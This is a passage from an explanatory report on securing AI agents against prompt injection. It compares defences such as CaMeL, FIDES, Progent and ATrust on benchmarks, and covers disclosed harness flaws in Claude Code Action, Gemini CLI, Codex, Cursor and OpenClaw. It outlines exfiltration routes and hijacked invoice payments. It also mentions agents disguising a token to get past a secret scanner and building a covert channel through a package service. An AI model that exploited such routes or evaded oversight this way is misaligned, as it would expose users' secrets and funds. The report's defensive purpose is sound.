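Under this rule, the assistant's summary of Acme's email is untrusted, even if it says "confirmed". If the memory software saves the "untrusted" label with the summary, the summary is still untrusted when another clerk asks for a payment weeks later.

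The harness checks the labels before it runs a call. Kolluri and colleagues use two policies. Under the first, a call runs only if the decision to make it, and every argument that needs to be trusted, came from trusted data. Under the second, a call that sends data out runs only if every recipient may read that data. A payment has to meet the first policy, while an outgoing email needs to meet only one of the two. So the director can still have the assistant send a confidential file to an outside lawyer, but a supplier's email can't make the assistant send it. The same policies would have stopped EchoLeak if Microsoft's software had treated fetching an image as sending data.

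The combination rule is very restrictive when applied to language models, because it is hard to tell which words in the context influenced an output and the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once the assistant has read one supplier email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, including a payment that the clerk explicitly asked for. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls this over-tainting. One remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads the untrusted text.

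### One invoice payment through CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines the Dual LLM pattern with labels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes its parts. A planning model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted content and must return its answer in a fixed format. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Each tool has a policy function that decides whether to allow a call.

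Suppose a clerk asks an accounts assistant built this way to pay Acme's latest invoice. The planning model reads the clerk's sentence and the list of tools, and writes this:

```
email = latest_invoice_email("Acme")
amount = extract(email, "total due", type=number)
account = ledger_account("Acme")
pay("Acme", account, amount)
```

The interpreter then takes over:

1. It fetches the email and marks it as coming from Acme. The planning model never sees the contents.
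2. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns the number 2,400. The email also says that Acme has a new account ending 4417. The quarantined model may believe this, but it has no tools and can return only a number. The interpreter marks the number as coming from Acme.
3. It looks up Acme's account and marks the result as coming from the ledger.
4. Before paying, it runs the policy function for payments. The payee came from the clerk and the account from the ledger, so both pass. The amount came from Acme, so the outcome depends on what the firm's policy says about amounts. A strict policy would make the clerk confirm the £2,400. A looser one might accept any amount that matches the purchase order.

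The new account number has no effect because the plan doesn't use it. If the clerk had asked the assistant to pay whatever account the email gave, the plan would have extracted the number, but the payment would have failed the check because the number's label named Acme. Acme can't bypass the check by rewording the email, because the policy function reads labels that the interpreter writes and an email can't change.

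Some attacks still get through CaMeL. Tallam and Miller point out that it trusts the user's request, so a clerk who pastes in text from a phishing message exposes the planning model to it. CaMeL also doesn't inspect the agent's final answer, so a line hidden in a PDF could turn up in a summary and fool the reader. Data can also leak indirectly. If a plan makes one harmless web request for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can read the website's log can learn the number by counting the requests.

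Kolluri and colleagues add that these designs treat tools as trusted. The planning model needs tool descriptions to write a plan, so a hostile description, like the ones Invariant Labs demonstrated, could still influence the plan.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which gives the planning model more freedom. The model chooses each step as it goes and receives trusted tool results directly. When a result is untrusted, the software replaces it with a variable name, which the model can pass to other tools without the result entering its context. If the model needs the result itself, it can open the variable, but its context then counts as untrusted, and the policies block tool calls that require a trusted context.

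FIDES also allows a compromise for tasks that depend on what an email says. Suppose a user wants a calendar event if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The planning model can have the quarantined model read the emails and answer only yes or no. An attacker might change the answer but can't fit an instruction into it, so a policy can reasonably let the planning model act on the answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings and a set of attacks planted in the data the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the model and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against FIDES. (AgentDojo's own scoring counted three, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was a real success. Their count leaves out attacks that only change the wording of a text.)

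The next table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows the loss from over-tainting, particularly in banking and Slack. FIDES recovers part of that loss by hiding untrusted text. It does worse in travel, where the policies allow many tools even in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble with the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

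A better model can't recover all of the banking tasks. In 44% of them, the right action depends on what the agent reads. For many of these, the user asks the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks these tasks on purpose because it can't distinguish a file the user wrote from one an attacker edited.

The labels in this test were also better than a firm could expect to have. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a firm has no list of the attacks it will face.

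A decision can be wrong even when the labels are accurate. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw only the trusted amounts and dates, decided that a large payment looked suspicious, and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The change violated no policy, because nothing untrusted had influenced the decision.

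### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies rules to tool calls instead of labels to data. Each rule names a tool and limits its arguments, such as allowing messages only to a particular colleague. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that matches none of them. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, so Progent is in effect an attempt to work out T, what the task needs, for each request.

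The rules sometimes have to change partway through a task, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the director asks for a list of unpaid invoices, and the first rules allow only reading the ledger. The assistant then reads an email that leads the rule-writing model to add the payment tool. Before the change takes effect, an SMT solver (a program that settles questions of logic) checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they would, somebody has to approve the change. Changes that only tighten the rules take effect automatically.

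On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. An operator can set Progent to approve every change automatically, but then the solver provides no protection.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent covers only tool calls, so it doesn't stop attacks on the text that the user reads, and that its guarantees depend on how good its rules are. One example rule from Shi and colleagues is too loose because it fixes the recipient of a message but allows any content, so an injection could still change what the message says.

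### Fixed plans in a changing environment

CaMeL's security depends on writing the plan before reading any untrusted data. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026), a position paper mostly by NVIDIA researchers, objects that such plans fail when the environment changes. In one example, a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot them. The plan uses an address that the service has since retired, so the call returns an error. To finish the task, the agent would have to read the new documentation and switch to the new address, but a fixed plan only lets it repeat the failed call.

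A plan can include branches for errors that its author expects, but some work can't be planned that way. A programmer fixing a failing test doesn't know what to do next until they read the error log, and each fix can change the next error. Branches also let an attacker who controls the data choose which one the agent takes.

Xiang and colleagues argue that fixed plans get good published results despite their brittleness because of how the benchmarks are designed. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy along the way, so a design that can't do this loses few points on it. The attacks are also fixed in advance rather than adapted to the defence being tested.

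AgentDojo's attacks are also dated. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a test of recent models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, on ten AgentDojo tasks with the researchers' own system prompt. AgentDojo's standard attack, a message that claims to come from the user and addresses the model by name, failed against all of the models. They acted more often on a request added after an ordinary payment note ("Sushi dinner"). A low attack success rate on AgentDojo may therefore be weak evidence that a defence works, because a recent model may resist the same attacks without it.

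In *ATrust*, Zhang and Lu (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of 60 longer tasks in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions it finds along the way. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | AgentDojo, no defence | AgentDojo, CaMeL | AgentDyn, no defence | AgentDyn, CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.6% | 32.2% | 45.0% | 0% |
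| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 33.9% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7% | 36.7% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.0% | 52.0% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 90.1% | 43.5% | 71.7% | 0% |

The zeros on AgentDyn are what one would expect if Xiang and colleagues are right. CaMeL did stop almost all attacks, with attack success rates of at most 0.54%.

The AgentDojo figures are harder to interpret. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL a completion rate of 67%, well above any rate in the table, but don't say which model produced it. Weak models may explain part of the gap, because CaMeL's planning model has to write a correct program without seeing the data, and most of the models in the table are old or small. But Kimi-K2.5, the strongest of the five without a defence, completed fewer than half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it, so a weak model can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and Lu were also testing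 CaMeL as a competitor to their own design, and may have put less effort into making it perform well.

### A payment rule that fails both ways

Xiang and colleagues' second objection is to rules that stay the same for every task. CaMeL's policy for AgentDojo's payment tool, roughly, allows a payment if the recipient's identity came only from the user and the recipient is allowed to see all the payment details.

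A rule that a payment's recipient must come from the user can block a legitimate bill. If a user writes "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com", the payment fails because the payee's details are in the invoice, not the request. The rule can also allow a manipulated amount. If a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers he bought at a certain shop, and the agent looks up the price online, an injection on the web page can raise the price. The rule allows the inflated payment because the recipient came from the user.

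For an accounts department, the more serious of the two failures is accepting bank details from the invoice itself. This is a common method of fraud, so a firm might want a person to check the first payment to any new payee. The unchecked amount is also a gap, but a firm can close it with another rule, such as comparing the amount with the purchase order. That gap is harder to close for a personal assistant, because personal purchases such as flowers have no purchase order.

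Writing such rules for every tool takes a lot of work. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of internal services would end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also cites CaMeL as a design that takes a lot of effort to implement.

Tallam and Miller suggest scaling the checks to the risk. Reading non-sensitive data would need only a basic check of where the inputs came from. Changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if any input was untrusted. Payments and outgoing emails would keep the full checks and also need multi-factor approval (for example, a password and a code sent to a phone). This would spare users many pointless refusals. The inflated payment for the flowers would still pass a rule that ignores the amount, but somebody would have to approve it and might notice the price.

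### A judge that sees only structured input

If plans and policies have to change during a task, something has to decide which changes are acceptable. Xiang and colleagues think fixed rules can't always do this. A program can detect that the billing agent is trying to replace one address with another, but it can't determine whether the new address makes sense for the task. They therefore accept a language model as the judge, provided the system strictly limits what the model can see and decide.

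In the billing example, the judge would receive a structured record of the task so far and the proposed change to the plan, but not the web page where the agent found the new address. An attacker who controls that page then couldn't write to the judge directly. Anthropic similarly hides tool results and the agent's explanations from Claude Code's classifier.

The attacker can still influence what the agent proposes. If the page gives an address on the attacker's own server, the judge receives an ordinary request to fetch invoices from a plausible location. The judge's verdict also comes from a model, which Xiang and colleagues concede rules out a complete guarantee, though they point out that human assistants fall for phishing too. They aim to make attacks require knowledge and investment, not just a sentence pasted into a web page. They propose the judge but report no tests of it.

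One approach is to use ordinary code wherever it is enough. For example, before the agent reads a company's financial page, a model could write a small program that takes only the revenue from the fourth-quarter row, requires it to be a number, and discards everything else. The model would write the program without seeing the page, so hostile text there couldn't influence the code.

A person would still have to answer some questions. When a user asks for a summary of "urgent" emails, even a perfect model can't determine what that user considers urgent. A bug report may include instructions for a coding agent to download and run a script to reproduce the fault, and the developer or the company should decide whether to take that risk.

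### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that the usual comparison overstates the drawbacks of enforcement. Studies compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected agent that may take any action without approval. A fair comparison has to count the approvals that unprotected agents need in practice, because companies rarely let them act so freely. GitHub Copilot in the Visual Studio Code editor, for example, lets the agent read on its own but asks the user to approve other tool calls.

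They propose two measures. The first is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks that an agent completes. The second is the task completion rate with at most k approvals per task:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent finishes entirely on its own. Prudentia is a version of FIDES that gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, so that it can look for a way to complete the task that won't need approval. Before opening a variable, the model has to give a reason and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

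Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which marks it as trusted. If an email contains ten jobs that each need a restricted tool, Prudentia can interrupt the user once to endorse the email instead of ten times to approve the calls.

The results on AgentDojo with GPT-5 were:

| Agent | Completed with no limit on approvals | Completed with no approvals | Total approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
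| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| The same agent with labels and policies | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

By this measure, enforcement saves work, but the advantage depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES.

Prudentia blocked every attack on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, and needed no approvals. But WASP's two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, don't require the agent to read anything untrusted.

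Kolluri and colleagues count approvals in runs without attacks, and assume that a person would stop any harmful call that reached them. That assumption is optimistic, given how many testers approved a plainly dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. Endorsement also makes each answer matter more, because a user who endorses a ten-item email without noticing an eleventh, hidden instruction has marked the attacker's text as trusted.

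The extra planning makes each task more expensive. With GPT-4o, the basic agent with labels cost an average of 0.4 to 1.1 cents per task, depending on the setting, while FIDES cost 1.5 to 3.3 cents and Prudentia 3.9 to 6.3 cents. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs. Six cents is negligible for an agent that pays £15,000 invoices, but a tenfold increase could matter to a company that runs millions of small tasks.

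### ATrust

Zhang and Lu try to recover lost tasks by letting the set of trusted information grow as the agent works. Their design, ATrust, starts by trusting only the user's request. When a tool returns a result, a small language model trained for the purpose splits it into pieces and marks each as related or unrelated to the task. The related pieces join the trusted set, which helps guide the agent's next step and the sorting of the next result. The small model leaves out an injection because the task doesn't need it, as it would a newsletter, and doesn't look for malice.

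With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, ATrust reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 4.4%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 63.3% of tasks with ATrust and 53.3% without it, perhaps because it had less irrelevant text to process. AuthGraph, another defence, completed 51% of tasks and let through 2% of attacks. ATrust increased token use by only 9% to 16%.

The growing trusted set also improved security. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, ATrust let through 3.6% of attacks with the growing set and 14.0% when it compared everything with only the original request. The special training mattered even more. When Zhang and Lu replaced the specially trained small model with Qwen3-Coder, a much larger general-purpose model, 35.1% of attacks got through.

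ATrust does not enforce a boundary the way CaMeL and FIDES do, because the model that decides what to trust reads the attacker's text. Zhang and Lu tested this weakness by adding one sentence before each injection to say that the following sources were all trusted and useful. This raised the attack success rate from 3.6% to 12.1%. Separately, an automated method for improving the attacks raised the rate to 8.3%. Both rates are far below the 50.2% for an undefended agent, but both attacks were less persistent than those Nasr and colleagues used to break other defences.

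Relevance is also a poor substitute for trust when an attacker lies about the task. ATrust relies on injections pulling the agent away from what the user wanted. If a clerk asks the assistant to pay Acme, an attacker's email giving a false new account number for Acme is highly relevant, and the firm would still need to check the number against its ledger to find that it is wrong.

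## Why patching single routes leaves others open

A ledger check protects the firm only if every payment goes through it. Suppose an email tricks the accounts assistant into paying the wrong account, and a programmer responds by adding the check to the code that handles emailed invoices. A month later, a saved note leads the assistant to pay another wrong account through different code that lacks the check. The programmer repaired only the route described in the bug report, but complete mediation requires a check on every route to a payment.

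### Counting the routes

A route is a path from outside text to an action with consequences. The text arrives through some channel, stays somewhere for a while, and then influences what the agent does. Suppose the accounts assistant has:

- four input channels: supplier emails, attachments, tool descriptions and messages from other agents
- three places where it keeps state: the context, its saved notes and a shared folder
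- five consequential actions: paying an invoice, scheduling a payment, editing a supplier's record, sending an email and sharing a file

If text from any of the four channels can reach any of the three places, and from there influence any of the five actions, there are 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 routes. Where the programmer puts a fix determines how many of them it closes.

| Where the fix goes | Routes closed | Routes left |
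| --- | --- | --- |
| On the one route in the bug report | 1 | 59 |
| At one action | 12 | 48 |
| At one input channel | 15 | 45 |
| At one place where state is kept | 20 | 40 |
| At all five actions | 60 | 0 |

At one bug report a month, fixing the routes one at a time would take five years, provided nobody added a tool. The count of routes is also too low, because text can move from an email into a note and from the note into the shared folder before it has any effect. If text can pass through one, two or all three places in any order, there are 15 ways through them instead of three. That makes 300 routes, which five checks at the actions would still cover.

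A check on the payment is harder to evade than checks at the four input channels, although in theory both would cover every route. The payment check can compare the account with a record that the supplier can't alter. A check on incoming text has to decide whether the text is hostile, and rewording can defeat it, as happened with the classifier in EchoLeak.

The five checks depend on the list of actions being complete. If the programmer forgets that the assistant can edit supplier records, an attacker can change the ledger and then pass the payment check.

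### Three rounds with Claude Code Action

Many software projects run coding agents automatically. When somebody opens an issue (a bug report or request) on GitHub, a workflow starts the agent, which reads the issue, runs commands and posts a reply. The machine that runs the workflow often holds secrets, such as the keys for publishing new versions of the software. Nobody approves each step, so the harness has to prevent a stranger from using an issue to get access to those secrets.

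Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the company Novee Security, attacked workflows of this kind at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He disclosed his findings in late July 2026 and presented the full attacks in August at Black Hat, a security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each company's agent on the company's own repository with the default configuration, so the companies could not blame a customer's settings.

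Meged's longest series of findings concerned Claude Code Action, the package that runs Claude Code in GitHub workflows. Anthropic's software ran 23 checks on commands for signs of injection. Meged found a command that passed because the checks treated part of it as plain text, but the program that received it ran that part. Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the shell. Meged next extracted secrets with commands that the harness approved automatically because they only read data. After another fix, he got them out through a website that the harness had approved in advance.

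OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, lists the website flaw as *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). Claude Code had approved the site by hostname alone, so requests to any address on it, including pages that outsiders control, skipped both the permission prompt and the user's own restrictions on tools. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163. Its severity score is 6.0 out of 10, and according to the record, an attacker first has to get text into Claude Code's context. Anyone with a GitHub account can do that in a workflow that reads public issues.

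In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged says that each of Anthropic's fixes closed the hole he had reported, and that the fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy. But each fix also changed what counted as safe, and from that he could see where to look next. The attacks became harder to detect with every round. The last one needed no connection to an attacker's server, wrote nothing and left no logs. Patching single routes may therefore leave fewer openings but make attacks through the remaining ones less likely to be noticed.

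Anthropic paid Meged a bounty in each round. He thinks this was right, but worries that paying for one bug suggests the company has dealt with the problem when the underlying weakness remains.

Novee builds agents for automated security testing, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but others have found separate flaws in the same package. On 5 June, Microsoft (2026) reported that the action could expose workflow secrets when the agent processed untrusted GitHub content. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw in how the action used a maintainer's approval. The approval was supposed to cover only text that existed when the maintainer gave it. But the software could take the cutoff time from an event caused by a user with fewer rights, which let newer text into a run with more authority. Anthropic confirmed this flaw and rated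 it 7.5.

### Gemini CLI and Codex

Google's Gemini CLI is a coding agent that can also run in automated workflows. Meged attacked it in the configuration that Google's documentation recommends for workflows that process untrusted input. The advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), dates from 24 April and gives the highest possible severity, 10.0. (Google's score and Anthropic's 6.0 use different versions of the scoring system, so they aren't directly comparable.)

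The advisory covers two flaws in Gemini CLI. First, when it ran without a person present, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, even if the folder contained a stranger's proposed changes. Second, in a mode that approves tool calls without asking, it ignored the details of the allowlist, a list of the only commands the agent may run. As a result, an operator who allowed one harmless shell command had allowed all of them.

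Google's fix changed more than the reported route. From version 0.39.1, the program loads a folder's settings only after someone has declared the folder trusted, whatever the mode, and the policy component checks the allowlist in automatic mode too. Google warned that this would break some workflows and that others might fail silently. Meged prefers this response to Anthropic's because Google described it as an update to the trust model, and so identified the problem as structural.

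Users whose workflows handle untrusted input still have to harden them according to Google's guidance, and then set the same variable that declares a folder trusted. A user who sets the variable without hardening the workflow restores the old exposure.

In OpenAI's Codex, the weakness was a workspace shared by two stages of a workflow. The first stage could write to a file of agent instructions, and the second stage, which had more authority, loaded that file as trusted. Codex's sandbox protects certain paths, but a list of protected paths covers only the files its author thought of. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and, according to Underhill (2026) in *Black Hat 2026*, also documented the instruction file as untrusted input.

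OpenAI made the split in its own repository. Underhill reports that the researchers warned that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable. Witts writes that the companies have patched all the vulnerabilities. Both can be true because a patch to the product doesn't rearrange a workflow that a customer wrote.

### Safe verdicts that later stages inherit

Meged says that prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism in each case, and that the vulnerabilities lay in the harness's trust decisions and how they combined. For example, a harness approves a command because it only reads data, and a later step publishes the output by default. Neither decision is wrong alone, but together they send a secret to a public page.

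Reading a secret is safe only if the output stays on the machine, and publishing the output is safe only if it contains no secret. The harness recorded the read as "safe" but dropped the condition, so nothing triggered another check at the publishing step.

The accounts assistant could make the same mistake. Looking up a supplier's bank details changes nothing in the ledger, so the firm might approve all lookups in advance. It might also let the assistant answer suppliers' routine questions by email. A supplier could then ask for a competitor's bank details and receive them, even though the firm had approved each step as safe.

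This is a form of the trust inheritance Schwarz described, except that the later component inherits a judgment about an action instead of a claim in a text. That is also why testing each check separately can miss the flaw. A tester would find that the read-only check correctly identifies commands that change nothing and that the publishing step correctly posts what it receives.

Meged proposes validating trust again when a later stage uses the result. The publishing step, for example, would check what it is about to publish, regardless of how an earlier stage labeled it. He advises firms that already run agents to trace every path from an agent's output, or anything else the agent can influence, to any stage with different privileges.

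The remedy needs information that many harnesses don't keep. Before the last step publishes a text, it has to check whether the text came from a secret. The confidentiality labels described by Kolluri and colleagues would provide this information. Without labels, the step can only scan for text that resembles a password or key, and OpenAI's long-running model got past such a scanner by disguising its token. The separation that OpenAI introduced in Codex avoids part of the problem, because a stage that never receives a file can't rely on an earlier decision about it.

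### Cursor's allowlist

Cursor, the coding agent in which Invariant Labs tested hostile tool descriptions, had a flaw that combined an unchecked route with an inherited verdict. Users could let Cursor run commands automatically and restrict it to an allowlist. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-22708* explains that some commands built into the shell could run without being on the list or having the user's approval. Those commands could change shell environment settings that influence how trusted commands behave.

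The check did not cover every command, which is a failure of complete mediation. It also identified approved commands by name, although what a command does also depends on the environment it runs in. A user might approve a command that lists a project's versions, and an injected instruction could alter the environment before the command runs so that it does something harmful.

Pillar Security found the flaw. Lisichkin (2026) writes in *The Agent Security Paradox* that the attack worked even when the allowlist was empty. A user who had approved nothing would reasonably have expected the agent to ask before running anything. The flaw has a severity score of 7.2, and Cursor fixed it in version 2.3. NVD published its entry for the flaw in January 2026, three months before Google's advisory, which credits Lisichkin and Meged.

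### An audit of OpenClaw's code

One agent can accumulate many such flaws. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 602 security advisories that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. They recovered the vulnerable source code for 446 of these, of which 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity.

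The flaws fell into 84 classes. The largest was authorisation bypass, with 77 cases, followed by path traversal (reaching files outside the intended folder) with 31 and command injection with 30. Another 18 cases lacked a needed authorisation check. These faults are familiar in ordinary software, but they matter more in an agent because the code that builds prompts, loads tools and writes memories all runs with the user's full privileges, and nothing inside the program confines a mistake to the part where it occurs.

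Some input channels would be easy to overlook. According to one advisory, OpenClaw inserted the name of the working folder into its system prompt, so whoever named the folder could add text that the model would treat as a trusted instruction.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether software could find the flaws. They used Semgrep and CodeQL, two widely used programs that search source code for insecure patterns, first with general rules and then with 77 additional rules written for agents. They wrote the agent rules using only the 229 advisories from before 1 April and tested them on the 217 that came later.

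| Scanner | Later flaws found with general rules | Later flaws found with agent rules added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The test was lenient because it counted a flaw as found if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the repair later changed. Still, the comparison suggests that a firm learns little when an ordinary scanner gives few warnings about its harness. General rules target mistakes common in web applications and rarely match functions that load an agent's tools or save its memories.

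The additional rules also produce many false alarms. With them, Semgrep produced 3,473 warnings on OpenClaw's code in June, and CodeQL produced 3,756. The researchers inspected 25 warnings from each tool and judged three from each, or 12%, to be correct. If an engineer needed ten minutes per warning, checking Semgrep's list alone would take more than 14 working weeks.

Denylists that omit something they should forbid were among the hardest flaws to find. Even with the new rules, Semgrep found 37.5% of them and CodeQL found 50%. The code that reads a denylist looks the same whether or not the list is complete, and a scanner can find a missing check only if somebody has specified what needs checking.

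The study covers only reported flaws in one product. The high count partly reflects how many people were looking at OpenClaw, so it doesn't show that OpenClaw is worse than an agent with five advisories. But reports kept arriving throughout three and a half months of repairs.

### Adding checks to Linux and the X server

Engineers faced the same problem in the early 2000s, when they added authorisation checks to large programs that had been written without them. These included the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the X server, which draws windows and passes keystrokes to graphical programs. Several users' programs can share one X server, so without checks, one user's program could steal a password that another user typed.

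Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha (2006), in *Retrofitting Legacy Code for Authorization Policy Enforcement*, divide such a retrofit into three steps:

1. Identify the security-sensitive operations, such as creating a window or pasting text.
2. Locate every place in the code that performs one of them.
3. Insert a check at each place, which asks a reference monitor whether the user's program may perform the operation.

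Engineers did most of this work by hand. Ganapathy and colleagues report that it took about two years for Linux Security Modules, the framework of checks in the Linux kernel, and about two years for the X server, where the US National Security Agency began the work in early 2003. The X server team listed 59 sensitive operations, 22 of which involved windows.

Two years of work did not guarantee complete coverage. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002) observed that the Linux developers had put much effort into defining the interface for the checks and little into verifying their placement. In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) built tools to test the placement while the system ran. They noted that checks inside the kernel have security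 and speed advantages but are harder to verify than checks at its entrance, where programs make their requests. According to Ganapathy and colleagues, research in 2002 found violations of complete mediation.

Ganapathy and colleagues tried to automate the second and third steps. They made the X server perform an operation, such as opening a window, and recorded which functions it called and which data it changed. Then they compared this record with records of other activities, such as typing. Whatever appeared only when a window opened was probably part of opening it. This reduced the search from about a million lines of code to an average of 15 functions per result. A second tool then found every place where the same pattern occurred and inserted the checks.

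They added checks for window operations at 24 places with a few hours of manual work. Comparing this with two years isn't fair, because they covered only windows and started from the earlier team's list of operations. Their method may also miss patterns, since it learns only from what the server does during the recordings.

Progress after that was slow. Muthukumaran, Jaeger and Ganapathy (2012) reported in *Leveraging "choice" to automate authorization hook placement* that placing checks in the X server and the PostgreSQL database was still largely manual. The X server's access control specification, *XACE-Spec*, also identifies the difficulty of providing a check everywhere one is needed.

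### Where agents are easier, and where they are harder

The second step is much easier for an agent with a fixed set of tools, because the harness usually runs all calls through one or a few functions. The accounts assistant's programmer could put a check there and cover all five actions, whereas the X server needed 24 checks for its windows alone. Listing the sensitive operations is easier too, because each tool already has a name and a description of its inputs.

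The advantage shrinks when one of the tools is a shell. The harness still has a single function that runs shell commands, but the model can use it to write new programs. Someone protecting the X server can search its code for everything that opens a window, but searching the harness's code won't find a script the model hasn't written yet. So nobody can list all the commands that might send a file out or change a setting. Anthropic and Cursor both tried to judge such commands from their text, Anthropic with 23 checks and Cursor with an allowlist.

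Ganapathy and colleagues also relied on assumptions that agents can break. They assumed that the server would not try to defeat the checks or modify itself, but an agent may look for a way around a check that blocks its task, and some agents can edit their own settings. They also assumed that the users' programs could communicate only through the server or the operating system. OpenAI's agents found their own channel when they turned a software package service into a message board.

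For an agent with a shell, the checks therefore have to be on the resources themselves. However the model writes a script, the script can read only the files the sandbox exposes and connect only to the addresses the network allows. If only the payment tool holds the firm's bank credential, a script can't pay anyone, and the programmer has to check payments only in that tool.

But checks at that level have little information about what an action means. Ganapathy and colleagues explain why the operating system could not protect the X server's users by itself. To enforce a rule against copying text from a top-secret window into an unclassified one, it would have needed to recognize cut-and-paste operations, which happened inside the server. Similarly, a sandbox can detect that the payment tool is contacting the bank, but not whether the account number belongs to Acme. The accounts assistant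 needs both the sandbox, to keep other programs away from the bank, and the ledger check inside the payment tool, to check the payments made through it.

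## Missing labels, broad permissions and dependent workflows

A firm building a new accounts assistant can put the ledger check inside the payment tool before anybody uses it. If the assistant has already been running for a year, it has thousands of notes with no record of who supplied them, and a service account whose rights nobody has reviewed. The clerks have routines that rely on actions the check would block, and much of the software belongs to other companies. Writing the check may take an afternoon, but switching it on affects the notes, the account's permissions, the clerks' routines and the other companies' software.

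### Notes without a source

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of check that would have caught the note about Acme's new account. When the agent saves a memory, software outside the model records where the content came from and whether the user confirmed it. The six levels of trust, from lowest to highest, are "unknown", outside content, output from trusted tools, the user's history, facts the user has confirmed, and the system itself.

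When the agent proposes a tool call, ordinary code finds the memories that the call depends on, for example by matching the account number. It then compares the trust level of the least trusted memory with the risk of the action. Outside content can support a search, but a payment, an email, a deletion or a password change needs a fact that the user has confirmed.

Xu and colleagues used 726 recorded runs from AgentDojo in one of their tests. In 629 of them, outside text had become a memory that supported a harmful action in a later task. In the other 97, the user had confirmed the action. Without a defence, every attack succeeded. They then ran the check with complete records, with some source records removed, and on memories that had no reliable provenance.

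| Source records | Unauthorised actions that went ahead | Confirmed actions that went ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0 of 629 | 100% |
| 10% missing | None | 88.7% |
| 20% missing | None | 81.4% |
| No reliable records | None | 0% |

None of the 629 attempts succeeded, so the true success rate on such cases is probably below 0.5%. The last column shows only whether the check let confirmed actions through, not whether the agent finished its tasks.

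The losses are close to the share of missing records, probably because most actions depended on a single memory. A task that needs three labelled notes would do worse. If 20% of the labels are missing at random, all three are present only 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time.

A retrofit starts in the bottom row of the table, since every existing note predates the labels. A model can't reliably infer where an old note came from by reading it, because a note that says "confirmed" doesn't show who confirmed it. Xu and colleagues also tested this approach. A strict version blocked every confirmed action, and a lenient one let through 98.4% of the attacks.

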